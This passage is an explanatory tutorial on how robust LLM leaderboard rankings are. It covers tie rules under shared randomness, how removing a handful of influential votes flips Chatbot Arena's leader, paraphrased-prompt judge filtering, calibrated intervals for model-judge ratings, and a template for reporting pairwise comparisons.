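R has the highest win rate when the models use separate random numbers, and P has the highest when they share them. More data would not change this. Sharing random numbers turns lucky wins into ties, which earn no credit in the win rate. Both models in a pair lose the same number of lucky wins, so their half-credit scores stay the same and P ranks first on that score either way. The reversal therefore comes from the tie rule as much as from the randomness.

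The effect was smaller in an experiment with six Llama models. With separate randomness, an 8-billion-parameter model and a compressed copy of it tied for first place, at 38.6% and 38.3%. With shared randomness, the original alone came first, with 36.7% against the copy's 35.6%. The intervals with separate randomness barely overlapped, so a direct test might have distinguished the two models even without shared randomness. Sharing randomness is most useful for comparing versions of one model, and it requires models that use the same set of tokens.

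### Removing the most influential votes

A leaderboard with tens of thousands of votes can still depend on very few of them. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, search for the smallest set of votes whose removal changes the top model:

1. Fit a Bradley-Terry model to all the votes and choose two models, usually the closest pair.
2. Estimate how much the gap between them would change without each vote. This influence score avoids refitting the model thousands of times. It depends largely on how surprising the vote was. If a strong model has a 95% chance of beating a weak one, a loss differs from the expected score by 0.95, compared with 0.5 for a loss in an even match.
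3. Remove the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead, up to a chosen share of the data.
4. Refit the model to the remaining votes and check whether the order has really changed.

To test a top five instead of a single leader, the method compares models inside the group with models outside it. A check on about 50,000 votes takes less than three minutes on a laptop.

The table compares the number of votes that had to go with the effect of removing 1% of the votes at random, which the researchers did 100 times:

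| Dataset | Votes | Removed to change the leader | Share | Same leader after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, people | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% | 77% of trials |
| Chatbot Arena, model judge | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% | 100% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% | 100% |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% | 100% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% | 100% |
| MT-Bench, model judge | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% | 100% |
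| MT-Bench, people | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% | 100% |

Removing two votes from Chatbot Arena swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In both votes, one of these versions had lost to a much weaker model. GPT-5.1 later judged that a typical user would have preferred the GPT-4 answers. An evaluator can inspect such votes for mistakes or manipulation, but deleting them just because they are influential would favour the model that lost.

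The two versions were almost level to begin with. When Huang and colleagues left out all comparisons involving the second-placed model, changing the leader took 38 votes instead of two. Ranking by intervals, which allows models to share first place, also raised the number of votes needed, to 29.

The researchers think MT-Bench is more robust because experts voted on carefully designed questions. That is plausible, but MT-Bench also has only six models, so a larger share of its votes directly affects the top two. The Arena's 0.003% is a share of all votes, including those that involved neither of the top two models. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the experts or the questions helped. Rankings based on human votes were not consistently more or less fragile than those based on model verdicts. The problem also isn't limited to language models, since removing 17 of 109,892 basketball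 games changed the top-ranked NBA team.

None of these percentages is the probability that a ranking will flip. Suppose A beats B in 5,200 of 10,000 direct comparisons. A's lead is four standard errors, so a new sample of voters would almost never reverse it. But removing 401 of A's wins, about 4% of the votes, puts B ahead. With ten times as many votes in the same proportions, a new sample would be even less likely to reverse the lead, but removing about 4% of the votes, all wins for A, still would.

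Removing 1% of the Arena's votes at random, or about 575 votes, usually left the leader unchanged, and removing 0.1% left it unchanged in 97% of trials. The worst-case test instead checks whether a few careless or dishonest voters could have decided the result, and on that dataset they could have. A dataset can pass this test and still be fragile, because the method may miss votes that matter only in combination.

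### Paraphrased prompts and calibrated intervals

The wording of a prompt can affect a ranking too. Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, had GPT-5.2 write four paraphrases of each MT-Bench question. For every version, a judge compared all 190 pairs of 20 models. The researchers counted the cycles in each set of 190 verdicts, kept the half of the sets with the fewest cycles, and used those to rank the models.

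They measured success by agreement with the Arena's ranking. With GPT-5 as the judge, the average rank correlation was 0.85 with the original questions, 0.86 with the paraphrases added and 0.89 after dropping the inconsistent sets. With a smaller judge, M-Prometheus-14B, the correlation rose from 0.81 to 0.83 and then to 0.86. For both judges, however, dropping the inconsistent sets lowered agreement on humanities questions.

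To check whether a conclusion depends on wording, an evaluator should report the unfiltered results alongside the filtered ones, because the filter removes some of the disagreement that the check is meant to find. Huang, Sun and Yang also warn that a consistent judge can be inaccurate. For example, a judge that always prefers the longer answer produces no cycles. If models really do beat one another in a cycle, the filter hides it.

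Calibrated intervals address a different problem, the gap between a model judge's ratings and people's. Bootstrapping the judge's verdicts measures only sampling noise, so collecting more verdicts can narrow the interval around a wrong rating, as happened in the OSCAR simulations. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* deals with this in two stages.

It first converts the difference between a judge's scores for two answers, s, into a probability:

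P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βs))

Human votes on other models determine β, which controls how much of a win each score difference counts as. If β is 0.5, a one-point difference counts as 62% of a win and a four-point difference as 88%, whereas ordinary ratings would count both as full wins. Across eight judges and 55 models, counting partial wins cut the average error from 45.9 to 17.9 rating points. The order of the models hardly changed, so the method mainly corrects the size of the gaps between their ratings.

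The second stage measures how far the judge's ratings were from the human ratings for models that have both. Dividing each error by the rating's standard error gives a list of multipliers. With 27 such models, the 26th smallest multiplier gives a 90% interval:

judge's rating ± multiplier × standard error

Using the first-stage probabilities instead of ordinary wins and losses made these intervals 39–70% narrower. The narrowest were still about 74 points wide on average, too wide to separate leaders seven points apart. The 90% coverage holds on average for new models that resemble the earlier ones, but not necessarily for a new kind of model or different prompts. The intervals also predict human votes, so they reflect any preference voters have for length or style.

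### What to report

Readers can apply their own conventions if the evaluator publishes the counts. This is what a report on A and B could contain, with an invented split by display order:

| Item | Entry for the example |
|---|---|
| Claim | A improves on the reference model more often than B does |
| Main convention, fixed in advance | Win rate, with ties counted as not won |
| A's wins, ties and losses | 33, 0 and 17 when shown first; 29, 0 and 21 when shown second |
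| B's wins, ties and losses | 17, 29 and 4 when shown first; 13, 31 and 6 when shown second |
| Exclusions | None |
| Formula | W / n for each model, with n = 100 |
| Result | A leads by 32 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 45 |
| Unit of resampling | The prompt, with different prompts for each model |
| Alternatives tried | Half-credit score, decisive win rate, win-or-tie rate |
| Reversals found | B leads by 13 points on the decisive win rate (interval −3 to 29) and by 28 on the win-or-tie rate (17 to 39) |
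| No reversal | A leads by 2 points on the half-credit score (−9 to 13) |
| Checks not run | Another reference model, another judge, a rerun of the judge, new answers |
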